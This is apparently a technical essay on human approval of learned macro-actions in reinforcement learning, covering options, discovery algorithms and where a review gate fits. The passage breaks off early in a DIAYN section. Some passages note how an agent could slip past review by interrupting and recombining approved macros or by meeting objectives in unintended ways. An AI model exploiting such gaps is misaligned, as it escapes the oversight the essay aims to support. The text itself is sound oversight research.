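# Growing an approved set of macro-actions by reviewing options an agent has learned

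## What an option is and what it means to approve one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called an agent learns by acting. After each action, its surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Most such agents may take any available action at any moment. An agent with an approved set may only choose from a list of multi-step behaviours, such as "dock with the charger", that people have already examined and approved. The list is short at first, and the agent eventually meets a task that nothing on it fits. Existing algorithms can learn new multi-step behaviours from an agent's experience, and these behaviours could be candidates for the list if people can check them.

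### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses a primitive action, the smallest action the environment accepts: one motor command, one key press, one move on a grid. The environment then returns a reward and a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of choosing each primitive action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time $t$ is

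$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step adds about 0.39 to the return. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state.

In this setup, each action lasts only one step. A robot crossing a building chooses joint torques thousands of times, and someone reading a log of those torques could learn almost nothing about where the robot was heading.

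### The option as a triple

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the option, a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the option may start. The policy $\pi$ picks primitive actions while the option runs. The termination condition $\beta$ gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops on arriving there. In their example of opening a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The option may start only where there is a door, and it stops when the door is open. In another example, a mobile robot docks with its battery charger. The designer defines the policy only for states with the charger in sight, and the option stops when the robot has either docked or left those states. A termination condition can therefore cover failure as well as success, which matters to anyone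 deciding whether to approve the option.

The standard test bed is a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The agent can move up, down, left or right, but it goes the intended way only two times in three and otherwise moves in one of the other three directions. Sutton and colleagues built eight options, two for each room, with one leading to each of the room's doorways. Each option can start anywhere in its room or in the room's other doorway. Its policy follows a shortest path to the target doorway while keeping the risk of entering the other one low. The option ends as soon as the agent is outside the room, and both doorways count as outside. The dissertation *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example of a similar option that starts in the bottom left corner, at cell (1,1), and heads for either doorway. The agent goes right, up, right, right, right,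 up, right and ends in the doorway at (6,3), so it takes seven primitive actions after a single decision.

A multi-step action was once called a macro-operator, which meant a fixed sequence of primitive actions. The word macro now means any option that an agent selects as if it were a single action. An option's policy chooses each step based on the current state. If a bad move throws the agent off course, the doorway option steers it back, whereas a fixed sequence of seven moves would continue into a wall. An option is also harder to review, because a person can read a sequence of seven moves, but to understand a policy they need to know what it does in every state it might reach, including the ones it reaches by accident.

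Researchers have neglected the initiation set more than the other two parts. Much of the later work ignored it because it is hard to learn from data, as Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues noted in *Options of Interest* (2020). *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), reports that methods often let an option start in any state, and that some stop it after a fixed number of steps. If a method does both, the reviewer receives a candidate with a learned policy but a default initiation set and termination condition. Something close to an initiation set has returned in language-model agents that operate computers. In *SkillHarness* (2026), stored skills have guards, which are conditions the environment must satisfy before the skill applies, and the planner suppresses a skill when the environment has drifted into an incompatible state.

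### Running a macro until it stops

Above the options sits a second policy, the policy over options, which looks at the state and picks among the options that may start there. In the commonest arrangement, call-and-return, the chosen option then has full control. It picks the primitive actions. After each one, a random draw with probability $\beta(s)$ decides whether the option stops, and only then does the higher-level policy choose again. If option $o$ starts in state $s$ and lasts $k$ steps, its value is

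$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k} + \gamma^{k}\, V(S_{t+k}) \right],$$

the discounted reward along the way plus the discounted value of wherever it ends. To plan with such quantities the agent needs an option model, a prediction of the reward an option collects and of the states in which it ends.

Options can make planning much faster. In the four rooms, with the goal in a doorway, planning with primitive actions spread correct values outward by one cell per sweep through the states. Planning with the doorway options gave every state an accurate value after two sweeps.

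Under call-and-return, the agent also cannot change course until the option stops. Sutton and colleagues therefore let it interrupt an option whenever continuing is worth less than choosing again, and they proved that with fixed options this never lowers the value of the overall behaviour. But if the agent can interrupt at any step, the termination condition that the reviewer read no longer determines where the behaviour ends, and the agent can combine parts of approved macros into a sequence that nobody reviewed. Whoever approves a macro therefore also has to approve the rule for executing it.

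### Primitives, options, or approved options only

Sutton and colleagues ran their four-room agent with three sets of actions: the four moves alone, the four moves with the eight doorway options, and the doorway options alone. Any agent can be set up in the same three ways. An agent with only primitive actions is the clearest case of a raw-primitive agent. An agent may also have both primitive actions and options, or only options. If it has only options and people decide which ones, it has an approved set.

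Most research concerns the mixed menu, which contains both options and primitive actions. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021), a work on discovering options for exploration, includes primitive actions in the option set, and Klissarov and colleagues define a higher-level policy that draws on both kinds. An agent with the mixed menu can still take any primitive action at any choice point, so approving or rejecting its options does not limit what it can do.

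Researchers have long wanted to limit an agent's choices. *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) reports that some researchers wanted to use multi-step actions to add to the agent's choices, while others wanted to constrain them, chiefly so that each part of the agent could ignore much of the state. The closest precedent for an approved set may be the hierarchy of abstract machines, a partial program that a designer writes and the agent completes by learning. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, the program requires the agent to carry an object to a door once it has picked it up, and the agent learns which object to pick up.

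*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* formalizes the options-only regime as a function that replaces the primitive actions with a set of options. The purpose is to reduce search. An agent with both options and primitives has more branches to consider at every choice, so dropping the primitives can speed up learning, though it may also leave the agent unable to reach any near-optimal policy. Khetarpal and colleagues saw a related effect in a maze with 16 options, where an agent with fewer options available at each choice point learned faster early on but ended with a poorer policy. Neither work was aimed at oversight, and neither used human approval to choose its options.

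A primitive action is itself an option that may start wherever the action is available, always takes that action, and stops after one step. Excluding primitive actions from the agent's choices is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, since a reviewer who approved the grid's four moves as options would make the agent unrestricted again. An approved list restricts an agent only while it lacks such options or while their initiation sets stay narrow.

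### The discovery loop and the place of the gate

Discovery algorithms differ a great deal, but Klissarov and colleagues fit them all to one template, a loop of four operations:

1. **Interact.** The agent acts with its current options and stores the experience.
2. **Specify objectives.** The algorithm decides what the options should achieve, often by defining an option reward, a signal internal to the option and separate from the reward of the task.
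3. **Learn options.** The algorithm trains each option's policy on its objective and settles where the option may start and when it stops.
4. **Improve the higher-level policy.** The policy over options learns when to use what is now available.

Their example is a robot that should learn to grasp an object. The second operation identifies grasping as a useful subgoal and defines a reward that becomes positive when the robot holds the object. The third trains a policy on that reward, and perhaps lets the option start when the object is near and stop when the robot holds it. The fourth trains the higher-level policy to recognize when grasping helps with the task. Real algorithms vary the order and frequency of these operations. Some alternate all four continually, others finish discovery before the agent does anything else, and some use a fixed dataset and skip the first operation.

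The template has no step where a person reviews an option. The third operation returns a new option set and the fourth starts using it, so an approval gate would go between them. Newly learned options would enter a pool of candidates, and a reviewer would admit, return or reject each one. The higher-level policy could use only the admitted options. A returned option, such as a grasp, would go back to the second operation if its objective was at fault, or to the third if its training was.

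Options must also be approved before the next round of interaction, when the agent uses them. Approval cannot cover training, because an agent learning to grasp has to try things and fail. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that exploration that follows one coherent policy over a long stretch could do more harm than random actions, because a coherently bad policy may be more insidious. Training a candidate option therefore requires a simulator, recorded data or a separate safeguard, and approval can begin only after training ends.

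### What the reviewer approves

Approval applies to a frozen version of the whole triple, made up of the initiation set, the policy with its current parameters, and the termination condition. Freezing matters because many algorithms keep changing an option after the agent has started using it.

An option's name is not enough to approve it by. Klissarov and colleagues say that an option's identifier can be an index, a numerical code, a goal, a program or a phrase in ordinary language. When the identifier is a code that the algorithm infers from behaviour, training ensures only that different codes go with distinguishable behaviours, not that any code matches a behaviour somebody had in mind.

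A reviewer needs to examine an option's behaviour, even though its training objective is easier to review because it is short and often written by a person. Jong and colleagues pointed out that an option is formally the solution to a subtask, not the subtask itself. They thought this was a drawback for learning, and proposed abstract actions defined as subtasks, whose policies the agent could keep learning while it used them. The older definition is better for approval, because a subtask with an unfinished solution gives a reviewer no definite behaviour to inspect. Even a finished solution can satisfy the objective in ways its author would reject. The grasping reward, for example, turns positive when the robot holds the object, whether the arm went round the glass beside the object or through it. A footnote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* raises the same worry about hierarchies in general,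 that lower-level agents may take actions that do not serve the real goals of the agent above them.

Changing an option's initiation set, policy, or termination condition therefore makes it a new candidate. Suppose a reviewer has approved a door-opening policy for office doors. If an engineer later widens the initiation set to every door with a handle, the policy itself doesn't change, but the robot may now open a fire exit.

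### The case for reviewing at this level

A person could instead approve every primitive action. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a human watched every frame of an agent's first 4.5 hours of training on an Atari game and blocked catastrophic actions, then a classifier trained on those interventions took over. The researchers judged it infeasible for a person to watch over an agent for 100 million steps, and estimated that their implementation would need years of human time on other Atari games. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that humans cannot approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them, and that oversight needs structured decisions at defined intervention points instead.

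For the language-model agents now in use, those points mostly come during the run. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build such systems, describes three common patterns: the agent pauses for confirmation before a consequential action, a person inspects results before the agent commits them, or the agent runs alone until some risk signal makes it stop and ask. In each pattern, the human work recurs for as long as the agent keeps working. A gate for macros requires that work only once per behaviour, however often the agent later uses the macro. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already listed hierarchical reinforcement learning, the study of agents with such layers, as a promising approach to oversight that scales, because a top-level agent that makes few decisions might learn from very sparse rewards. The paper did not propose approving the lower-level behaviours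 in advance.

The other argument is that people can understand macros. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that hierarchy could provide "an interpretable interface for AI alignment", because the agent makes decisions that are more abstract than the ones its environment defines. In their example of a navigating robot, forces at the joints are hard to interpret, but a person can follow "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor", and can correct the robot at that level.

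They acknowledge that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour. Their table of discovery methods rates each family on credit assignment, exploration and transfer but not on interpretability, which fairly reflects what the field has worked on. The stairs example is also easier to review than an option at an approval gate would be. It makes the plan legible, but "reach the stairs" is still a stream of joint forces internally, and a reviewer would be approving that stream. The macros in the example also come with English labels, whereas a discovered option may have only an index.

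Some learned options are easier to understand than others, and Khetarpal and colleagues have evidence that interest functions help. They replaced the initiation set with a learned interest function, which scores how strongly each state favours starting an option, and trained four options for 500 episodes in the four-room grid. Averaged over 70 runs, the agent reached its goal in roughly 100 fewer steps than one that learned options without interest functions. Its options also specialised, most of them in particular rooms, while the comparison agent's options stopped everywhere and showed no such pattern. The researchers describe the options as more understandable as a side effect. Their support for this in the grid is a set of maps, one per option, that show the favoured states in bright colours. These maps are easy to read, but they require a state space that fits on a page, which a robot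 arm or a web browser does not have.

An approved set can grow from learned options only if reviewers can tell what a learned macro does, even when it is a trained network with a default start set and a time limit. They must also be able to review enough macros before an agent that can choose any primitive action at every step gains too large a lead over one limited to approved macros.

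## Generating candidates from the structure of the environment

Candidate macros for human review can come from the layout of the environment, meaning which states connect to which and how hard it is to get from one region to another. An agent can learn this layout by moving around, often before it has earned any reward, and several algorithms turn the layout into options. Depending on the algorithm, a reviewer may receive an option that ends at a place a person can point to, one that follows a direction in a learned representation, or one that ends when one part of an image looks a certain way.

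### Options that lead to a bottleneck

A bottleneck is a small region of states that the agent must pass through to reach a larger one. The usual example is a doorway. Another is a key in a video game, because a player who holds the key can enter levels that were closed before. Klissarov and colleagues describe the discovery of bottleneck options as a short procedure:

1. The agent collects trajectories, which are records of the states it passed through.
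2. The algorithm builds a graph from them, with a node for each state and an edge wherever the agent can get from one state to another in a single step.
3. It searches for states that many routes share.
4. For each such state $b$, it defines an option reward that is 1 in $b$ and 0 elsewhere.
5. It trains a policy on that reward and adds the option to the set.

By default, the option can start anywhere and stops when it reaches $b$. Some methods let it start only in the region that leads to the bottleneck. Many implementations add a step limit.

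Most of the research has gone into the third step. An early answer, from McGovern and Barto in 2001, was diverse density, a score that is high for states that occur on successful trajectories and not on failed ones. Let $p_i(s)$ be the share of its steps that trajectory $i$ spends in state $s$. Klissarov and colleagues give a formula that multiplies these shares over the successes and their complements over the failures:

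$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{i\ \text{succeeded}} p_i(s) \;\times \prod_{j\ \text{failed}} \bigl[1 - p_j(s)\bigr].$$ Suppose an agent has two successful trajectories and one failure, each ten states long. A doorway that appears once in each success and never in the failure scores $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.01$. The starting state appears once in all three and scores 0.009. A corner that the agent visited in only one of the successes scores 0. One failure hardly separates the doorway from the start, but after twenty failures the starting state would score about 0.001 and the doorway still 0.01. The goal itself scores as high as the doorway, so a high score alone does not prove that a state is a passage to somewhere else.

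The algorithm turns every state above a chosen threshold into a subgoal. Someone must label which trajectories succeeded, which ties the options to one task. Stolle and Precup removed this dependence a year later by giving the agent many goals and picking the states it visited often whatever the goal.

Other methods use the graph alone. The Q-Cut algorithm treats the graph as a network of pipes and computes how much could flow from a start state to a goal state. By a classical theorem, the largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity of any set of edges whose removal would separate the start from the goal. When the start and goal are in two rooms joined by one doorway, this minimum cut falls at the doorway, because everything that flows between the rooms has to go through it. Betweenness measures how likely a state is to lie on the shortest path between two other states. If two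 rooms of nine cells each are joined by a single doorway cell, the 18 room cells form 153 pairs. In 81 of those pairs the two cells are in different rooms, so the doorway lies on the shortest path for just over half of all pairs, a much larger share than for any corner cell.

An option that leads to a bottleneck is especially convenient for a reviewer because it comes with a target, and on a floor plan the target has an ordinary name, such as the doorway between the kitchen and the hall. The candidates are also few, because the environment contains only so many bottlenecks. In the standard grid with four doorways, Sutton and colleagues built eight options, one for each exit from each room. The target doesn't specify the route, so the reviewer still has to find out what the agent does on the way.

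Bottleneck methods depend on recognizing a state when the agent returns to it. An agent that sees images rarely receives the same image twice, so visit counts stay near one and the graph breaks into long chains. Some environments, such as an open field, also have no clear bottlenecks.

### Eigenoptions on a path of four states

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, started from the same kind of graph but did not look for bottlenecks. Their method assigns each state a number so that neighbouring states get similar numbers, then rewards the agent for moving to states with higher numbers.

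The numbers come from the graph Laplacian, $L = D - A$. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two states are neighbours and a 0 everywhere else. The matrix $D$ has the number of neighbours of each state on its diagonal. For a corridor of four states, 1–2–3–4, the two end states have one neighbour each and the middle states have two, so

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

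An eigenvector of $L$ is a vector $e$ for which $Le = \lambda e$, where the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If $e$ has length 1, then $\lambda$ equals the sum of $(e[s] - e[s'])^2$ over all pairs of neighbours. A small eigenvalue therefore means that the numbers change little from one state to the next, and researchers call such an eigenvector smooth. The smoothest of all gives every state the same number. Its eigenvalue is 0 and it is useless here, because no move would ever earn anything. The second eigenvector of the corridor is

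$$e \approx (0.65,\ 0.27,\ -0.27,\ -0.65),$$

with an eigenvalue of about 0.59. It orders the states from one end of the corridor to the other.

Machado and colleagues define the option reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ as the change $e[s'] - e[s]$, where $e$ is an eigenvector, and call this reward an eigenpurpose. Since $-e$ is also an eigenvector, they use both signs and get two options from each eigenvector.

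| Move | Reward from $e$ | Reward from $-e$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| 2 to 3 | −0.54 | +0.54 |
| 3 to 4 | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| 4 to 3 | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| 3 to 2 | +0.54 | −0.54 |
| 2 to 1 | +0.38 | −0.38 |

An agent that starts in state 4 and maximizes the reward from $e$ walks left and collects 0.38, 0.54 and 0.38. With a discount factor of 0.9, the walk is worth about 1.17. The option stops in state 1 because the agent can gain nothing more. A step to the right would give a reward of $-0.38$, and the step back would be worth only $0.9 \times 0.38 = 0.34$. If the sign of $e$ is reversed, the agent walks right and stops in state 4. The second eigenvector therefore produces two options that are easy to name, "go to the left end" and "go to the right end".

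The stopping rule also determines where the option can start. It can start in any state where some action has positive value under the eigenpurpose, and it stops in any state where no action does. The initiation set and termination condition that a reviewer sees therefore both follow from the objective, whereas many later methods supply only defaults. Machado and colleagues also proved that, with a discount factor below 1 and a finite number of states, every eigenoption has at least one state in which it stops, though the proof does not identify that state.

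Options from later eigenvectors are harder to describe. The corridor's third eigenvector is $(0.5, -0.5, -0.5, 0.5)$. One of its options goes from either middle state to the nearer end, and the other goes from either end one step inward, so neither has a single destination. The fourth eigenvector, about $(0.27, -0.65, 0.65, -0.27)$, alternates in sign. An agent following it from state 1 gets a reward of −0.92 for stepping to state 2 and then 1.30 for stepping to state 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted return for both steps is 0.25, so the option takes the agent from state 1 to state 3. With a discount factor of 0.5, the return is −0.27, so the option terminates in state 1. Because an eigenoption's behaviour depends on the discount factor as well as the eigenvector, a reviewer needs to know both.

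### The 2017 experiments

Machado and colleagues tested eigenoptions in an open 10 by 10 grid, an I-shaped maze and the four-room grid, all with moves that never fail. They used a normalized Laplacian, which rescales each entry by the numbers of neighbours. The options went to corners in the open grid and down corridors in the maze. In the four-room grid, the options from the smoothest eigenvectors led into particular rooms, and the fifth eigenoption was the first to end at the entrance of a doorway.

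The corridor of four states suggests why doorways come so late. Its largest reward is for the step across the middle, which the agent takes on the way to the end. A doorway between two rooms is the same kind of crossing. The numbers change quickly from one side to the other, so the eigenoption runs through the doorway and stops somewhere beyond it. Bottleneck methods also respond to the doorway, but their options end there.

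The researchers measured exploration by diffusion time, the expected number of steps a random walk takes to get from one randomly chosen state to another. The walk chose uniformly among primitive actions and options. Adding the first few eigenoptions made diffusion time longer than with primitive actions alone, but adding many made it much shorter. A long option can undo dozens of single steps, so an agent with few options keeps returning to the same places. Four doorway options, one per room, each leading to the closest doorway, had the same drawback, because the agent shuttled between rooms and seldom reached the outer corners.

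This finding is a concern for a set that grows one approval at a time, since the early additions may be the harmful ones. The agents tested could still take primitive actions. An agent limited to a few approved options could not leave the paths of those options at all, but Machado and colleagues did not test that case.

They also gave the agent the task of getting from the bottom left corner to the top right, where it received a reward of 1. It had 100 steps per episode and 250 or 500 episodes to learn, and they averaged the results over 100 trials. Eigenoptions helped in most settings, except when there were only a few of them, and the best results came with 64 options, which is 32 eigenvectors with both signs. In further tests with other starts and goals, the 64 eigenoptions beat the doorway options when the goal was far from a doorway, but the doorway options were more competitive when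 the goal was near one. Options that led to randomly chosen states did not work as a replacement for eigenoptions. The researchers added them in 24 different sequences, and most sequences increased diffusion time by several orders of magnitude until nearly every state had its own option.

In all these tasks, the agent used options only to find the goal and gather experience, and it learned a policy over primitive actions. The final behaviour used no options, so the figure of 64 does not estimate how many macros an approved set would need.

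A video game is too large for its Laplacian to be written out the way a grid's can be. For Atari 2600 games, the standard test bed for agents that learn to play from the screen, Machado and colleagues therefore built a different matrix, $T$, in which each row is the difference between two successive observations, $\phi(s') - \phi(s)$. If every transition of a small environment appears once in the rows, then $T^\top T = 2L$, so a standard decomposition of $T$ gives the eigenvectors of the Laplacian without building the Laplacian itself. In the Atari experiments, each observation was the console's 1,024 bits of memory, and $T$ had 25,000 rows.

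The decomposition produced 1,024 options for each game. In a grid, one would start with the smoothest options, but the researchers could not be sure that this ordering was meaningful when the data covered only part of the game, so they examined all 1,024. Some were clearly purposeful. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a road full of cars, some options moved the chicken to a particular lane, and option 445 scored 28 points although its training never used the score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player explores rooms full of traps and looks for keys, some options went to staircases, ropes and doors. The researchers were examining the options for a paper and did not have to approve any, but a reviewer would have been given the same thousand numbered directions in a computer's memory. Only a few were good, and a person would have had to watch them to name them. The policies were also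 crude, because the agent looked only one step ahead when choosing an action.

### Learning the directions from pixels

Klissarov and Machado (2023), in *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration*, made the method practical for large environments by learning the eigenvectors with a neural network instead of computing them from a matrix, and by doing so while the agent was still exploring. Their network takes an observation and outputs a few numbers, which approximate the values of the smoothest eigenvectors at that state. Researchers call these outputs eigenfunctions. Training pushes each output to change little between successive observations and forces the outputs to differ from each other. The reward for each option is the change in one output, as in the corridor.

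In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the first eigenfunctions pointed to stepping stones on the way to the key, whereas in earlier work people had to look through dozens of eigenfunctions to find the interesting ones. In a small key-and-door environment, the first eigenfunction led to picking up the key, because holding the key causes a lasting change in the agent's observations. This is a large improvement for a reviewer, since the useful candidates come first.

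The 2017 stopping rule requires accurate values for every action, which a neural network does not provide. Klissarov and Machado replaced it with a fixed 1/10 probability of stopping at each step, regardless of where the agent was. An option that would have gone to the left end and stopped instead headed left for about ten steps. The agent also used the options only for exploration, occasionally picking one at random, and never learned which of them were worth choosing for the task.

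Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, added that missing part. Their agent, Wayfarer, appeared in October 2026 and has three neural networks that learn at the same time from the same stored experience:

- The representation network learns the eigenfunctions.
- The skill network learns the options, two for each eigenfunction, one that raises its value and one that lowers it.
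- The main network learns from the game's score and chooses among all primitive actions and all options.

One of the $d$ eigenfunctions is constant and useless, so the agent has $2(d-1)$ options. Lintunen and Machado set $d = 6$ for every game, which gives Wayfarer ten options in addition to up to 18 primitive actions.

The agent can't control every slow change in the picture. In *Freeway*, the smoothest eigenfunction that the network learned directly from the screen followed the two slowest cars, so an option trained on it would have been rewarded for the movement of traffic. Wayfarer's representation network is therefore also trained to predict the agent's action from the observations before and after it, which favours features that the agent controls. With this training added, the smoothest eigenfunction followed the chicken's height, and its two options could easily be named "up" and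 "down".

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games that other researchers had selected because progress on them had been slow. They express results as human-normalized scores, in which 0 is the score of random play and 1 that of a human reference player. After 200 million frames and five runs per game, Wayfarer's median was 0.69, its interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) 0.65 and its mean 0.54. It beat two established agents without options, Rainbow and IQN, and roughly equalled DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and plays many copies at once. The average over all games hides large differences:

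| Game | Random play | Human | Rainbow | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 4,753 | 40 | 1,829 | 4,187 |
| *Private Eye* | 25 | 69,571 | 160 | 26,287 | 34,418 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,188 | 0 | 0 | 1,619 |
| *Beam Rider* | 364 | 16,927 | 16,930 | 35,640 | 5,077 |
| *Skiing* | −17,098 | −4,337 | −14,730 | −29,961 | −29,709 |

Wayfarer did best where the player has to travel far before anything counts. In *Skiing* it did worse than random play, and no agent finished with a positive score in *Pitfall!*

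To find out how much of this came from the options, the researchers removed them and retuned the remaining agent, which used only primitive actions. At 100 million frames, with three runs per game, the version with options scored 2.51 times as high by the median, 1.44 times by the interquartile mean and 1.21 times by the mean. Some caution is needed about the size of the gain, because the three measures differ widely and the median of ten games depends only on the two in the middle of the ranking. But all three favour options, and the comparison is clean because the two agents were otherwise similar.

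Wayfarer's main network can choose a primitive action at any decision point, so its results are not evidence about an agent that has only options. Lintunen and Machado took checkpoints from a run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, fed stored observations from each room through the main network and counted how often it chose an option. Choosing uniformly at random among the 10 options and 18 primitive actions would select an option 36 percent of the time. The network chose options more often than that soon after the agent found a new room, then shifted towards primitive actions as the room became familiar.

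The shift comes partly from how the agent is trained. When an option runs, the agent's memory stores the option for the first step and the primitive action for every later step, so the main network keeps learning to reproduce the useful behaviour without the option. The researchers intended this, because the options change as the representation changes, and a behaviour that was once useful may no longer be available under the same option number. The pattern is discouraging for a restricted agent, which would have to keep using options in the same rooms where Wayfarer comes to rely more on primitive actions. Lintunen and Machado did not measure how much this would hurt performance.

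Wayfarer's best demonstrations could also mislead a reviewer, because the researchers switched off termination to record them. By 6 percent of the training budget, a single option in *Private Eye* steered the investigator to a gun, which takes about 600 correct decisions with primitive actions. Later in training, it navigated streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes. In *Pitfall!*, one option crossed a deadly puddle, and another jumped over holes and climbed out when it fell in. In normal use, each option stops with probability 0.2 at every step, so it lasts five steps on average, or about a third of a second of play. Long journeys happen when the main network picks the same option repeatedly. A reviewer who approved "fetch the gun" based on the recording would have approved a behavior that the agent never runs without interruption.

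Two options kept their behavior in new places. Lintunen and Machado took them from a checkpoint at 0.4 percent of training, when the agent had seen only the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and tried them in rooms it had never entered. Option 9 still moved right and went down ladders. Option 8 still moved left by way of ropes, and it treated a pole as a rope. Both avoided skulls that would have killed the player. The researchers selected the two options themselves and call this kind of evidence anecdotal. Still, it shows that a description like "go left along the ropes" can hold beyond the place where the option arose, and an approval is more useful if the description remains true in many rooms.

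Reviewing ten candidates would take little work if they didn't keep changing. The skill network changes after every fourth step of play, or about 12 million times in a full run. Under the rule that a changed option is a new candidate, someone would have to choose which versions to freeze.

### Subgoals that ignore most of the picture

Wayfarer has few options because its designers fix the number in advance. Many other algorithms add an option whenever the agent encounters something new, so the number of options depends on how subgoals are defined. In September 2026, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris argued in *Going Beyond State-Reaching* that nearly all discovery algorithms define subgoals badly because they require the agent to recreate a whole state.

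In their example, a robot picks up a cup from a cluttered table. If the subgoal is the complete state at the moment of success, it includes the position of every other object. When the plate moves, the old option no longer applies, and the agent needs a new one for the same grasp. Options multiply with the number of arrangements until the agent has too many to choose from and makes no progress on its task. A person reviewing options for approval would likewise face hundreds of cup-grasping options that differ only in where the plate was.

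The remedy is to identify which parts of a state made it novel and ignore the rest. A novelty estimator gives each state a score that shrinks as the agent sees more states like it. The agent goes to a known subgoal and explores from there. If any state along the way scores more than one standard deviation above the running average, the algorithm compares the most novel state with low-novelty states from the same stretch of play. An image-segmentation model, pretrained on other images, divides the novel image into candidate objects. An attribution method then estimates how much each object contributed to the jump in novelty, and the algorithm keeps only the objects with unusually large contributions.

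These objects become the subgoal. The algorithm stores their image patches and builds a classifier that checks whether the current image matches them. When it does, the option earns a reward of 1 and stops. The option also stops after a fixed number of steps, 100 in *Montezuma's Revenge*. To decide whether to start an option, the agent estimates its chance of reaching the subgoal from the current state. In the two simpler test environments, it rules out options whose estimate is too low. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it only chooses them less often.

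Bagaria and colleagues compared this agent with two agents that had no options and with a version of itself that matched the whole image. They used a set of rooms with a key and a locked door, a simulated taxi and *Montezuma's Revenge*, with five runs each. The agent with limited subgoals finished best in all three. The whole-image version did reasonably well in the key-and-door rooms and poorly in the other two. Since an agent that fails to reach its subgoals also explores less, the researchers ran another test in *Montezuma's Revenge* that gave both versions the same fixed collection of novel states. The whole-image agent scored 0 and the other about 1,100. The researchers think the whole-image subgoals were too narrow to learn from.

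The number of options in *Montezuma's Revenge* rose quickly at first and then levelled off near 200, partly because a filter discards a new subgoal if an existing classifier has given a positive result within a few steps of it. Bagaria and colleagues give no count for the whole-image version, so they base their warning about an explosion of options on an argument about combinations and on that version's failure to learn. The argument is sound, but this work doesn't show whether the whole-image version would produce hundreds of options or tens of thousands.

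A person could describe many of the subgoals in words after looking at the boxes. In the key-and-door rooms, one option ends when the agent enters the locked room with the ball, wherever the key is and whether or not the door is open. Another ends when the agent reaches the middle room on the left while the key is in the hallway. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, one classifier fires when the player holds the sword near the skulls. A typical classifier there fired in about 71 different states, so the subgoals applied in more than one situation.

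Others would concern a reviewer. One classifier required the player to pick up a key while having exactly one life left, a coincidence that had once been novel. Some followed moving enemies, which the agent does not control. Matching is also looser than the boxes suggest. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a patch counts as matched when the overlap between two boxes exceeds 30 percent of the area they cover together, so "the player is at the top of the ladder" may register as true when the player is some way down it. The boxes show only the condition for stopping, not the behaviour that leads there, which comes from one network that all the options share.

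### The number of candidates and the ease of naming them

The numbers below come from different environments, so they indicate the order of magnitude and no more.

| Method | What the reviewer gets | Candidates | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck options | A target state | 4 in the four-room test by Machado and colleagues | By pointing at a map |
| Eigenoptions in a grid | A number for every state | 64 for the best results | Easy for the smoothest, then harder |
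| Eigenoptions in Atari, 2017 | A direction in the console's memory | 1,024 per game | Only by watching each one |
| Wayfarer | A direction in a learned representation | 10 at a time, in changing versions | By watching, with termination switched off |
| Subgoals on part of an image | A classifier and its image patches | About 200 in *Montezuma's Revenge* | Often from the patches |

If an option is defined by a place or a classifier, a reviewer can run it and see whether it does what it is supposed to do, such as end at the doorway or enter the locked room. An option defined by a direction has no such test, because whatever it does while its eigenfunction rises counts as success. People who watched Wayfarer's option 9 described it as moving right and going down ladders, but nothing in the training would have prevented it from doing something else in the next room. Lintunen and Machado's maps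 of their representation help a little. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the representation responded most to keys, doors, skulls, laser gates and parts of the status display, so a reviewer knows what to watch for but not how an option will respond to it.

Bottleneck options are the obvious choice for a first round of approvals wherever the environment has a usable map. Where the agent sees only images, subgoals on image patches look more promising than eigenfunctions, despite their larger number, because a reviewer can reject the one-life key and the moving enemies after a glance at the boxes. Wayfarer has the stronger results in play, but much of its options' value depends on a main network that can switch to primitive actions at any time, which an agent limited to an approved set cannot do.

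## Generating diverse skills and steering them with human judgement

Bottleneck options and eigenoptions come from how states connect, while skill discovery starts from behaviour. The agent learns, without a task reward, many ways of acting that an observer could tell apart. One training run can produce dozens of candidate macros, or even a continuous range of them. Behaviours that are easy to tell apart may still be dangerous or useless, so researchers have looked for ways to bring human judgement into training.

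### Rewarding behaviour that a classifier can recognize

The best-known method is DIAYN, short for *Diversity Is All You Need*, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. The agent has a single policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ with an extra input, a code $z$. Training repeats four steps:

1. The algorithm draws a code from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, for example one of four numbers with equal probability.
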